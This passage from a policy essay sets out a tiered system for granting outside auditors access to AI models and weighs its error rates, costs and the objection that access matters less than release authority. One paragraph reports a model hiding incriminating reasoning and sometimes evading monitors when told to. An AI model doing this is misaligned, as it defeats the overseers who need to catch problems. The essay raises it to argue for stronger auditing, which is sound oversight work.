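No design handled all three cases well, but each has a part worth using. With a tiered gate, the approver would depend on the risk of the access and the reason for the request.

| Situation | Who decides | Deadline | If an approver doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to an upcoming version with its safeguards on, and word probabilities | The developer, through a standing approval renewed each year | One business day to open the accounts | Access opens |
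| Versions without safeguards, activations, fine-tuning of a separate copy, and training data | The developer and an independent security reviewer, who must both agree | Five business days | The request goes to the neutral reviewer |
| A refusal, an unwanted limit or a missed deadline | A neutral reviewer, in the form of a judge-like panel | 15 business days, then a five-day pause for appeals | The panel's chair must decide within two more days |
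| Incident records, and supervised queries to the model involved | One duty officer at the regulator | The same day | A deputy decides |

**Standing approval** would let a vetted auditor start work whenever a new version was ready. It would include a retest of the final configuration, so that a problem like the one with GPT-5.5 would delay the release or appear in the auditor's report. Returning testers also work faster. OpenAI says its regular testing firms don't have to start from scratch with each model. But the same testers may keep missing the same weaknesses. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Each developer should therefore have standing approvals with at least two organisations.

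**Two approvers** would decide on riskier access. For recurring tests, they could approve the people, methods and security once a year and let the auditor repeat the test on each new model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biology filters off. With annual approval, it could do the same on a new model without spending up to five business days of an eight-day test waiting for approval.

More auditors may need access to internals as models get better at hiding their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI concluded that it was important to develop auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

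**The neutral reviewer** would hear both sides whenever the auditor thought the first decision was wrong. A developer that refused a request would have to propose a safer way to answer the same question. A request for a copy of the weights would need approval from both approvers and the panel, and the panel couldn't overrule the security reviewer on such a request.

**Urgent approval with later review** would start with an order to preserve files, logs and keys. The duty officer could then open the incident records and allow supervised queries to the model, but couldn't release weights. Access would lapse after three working days unless the panel confirmed it. If a government body was involved in the incident, a panel member would replace the duty officer and take no part in the later review.

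In the routine case, the auditor would start on the second day and have about nine days, including the retest. Incident investigators could start reading records the same day. The team whose request the developer had refused would wait up to five weeks after applying, including the pause for an appeal.

### Costs and the case against the gate

Appeals would correct many wrongful refusals but also give bad requests another chance. Suppose, as before, that each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. Two approvers who must both agree would wrongly refuse 19% of good requests. If every auditor wrongly refused appealed, and the panel made independent errors at the same rates as a single approver, only 1.9% of good requests would still be refused. But if everyone refused for a bad request appealed as well, wrongful grants would rise from 0.25% to about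 5.2%. If one in five appealed, they would rise to about 1.2%. The panel should therefore require new evidence or a specific error in the first decision before it hears an appeal.

Reading the requests wouldn't take many people. If ten developers each received six requests a year for riskier access, and two approvers each spent three days on every request, they would spend 360 working days a year in total, or fewer than two full-time jobs. It would cost much more to keep qualified people on call for emergencies and to pay a panel that understood the technology. Developers would also need staff to set up secure access. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, which would save time, but someone would still have to build the interfaces.

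A developer could adopt the standing approvals and the two-approver rule by contract. The neutral reviewer and urgent approval would need a law, because a company could otherwise ignore an order it disliked. Such a law might make developers more cautious about offering access voluntarily. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6's testers what it called "unprecedented access" to its safeguards without any legal duty. If lawyers feared that auditors would cite voluntary access as a precedent in later appeals, they might advise offering only the legal minimum. The law could reduce this risk by barring auditors from doing so, but the panel would then lose a useful way to spot unequal treatment.

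The strongest objection to focusing on access is that lawmakers should first give someone outside the company power over releases, because better access is of limited use if the company can ignore the findings. AISI had permission to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and found serious weaknesses in both, but OpenAI alone decided when to release them. Transformer points out that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators.

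This objection is mostly right about routine tests. A guaranteed testing period and a retest would help, but the developer could still release a model that had failed. The objection is weaker in the other two cases. OpenAI didn't intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule about releases wouldn't have given METR and Redwood any more evidence. And an official with power to block a release would need to know what was wrong with the model, which is hard to find out if the developer can refuse to show anyone the model's internals and training data.
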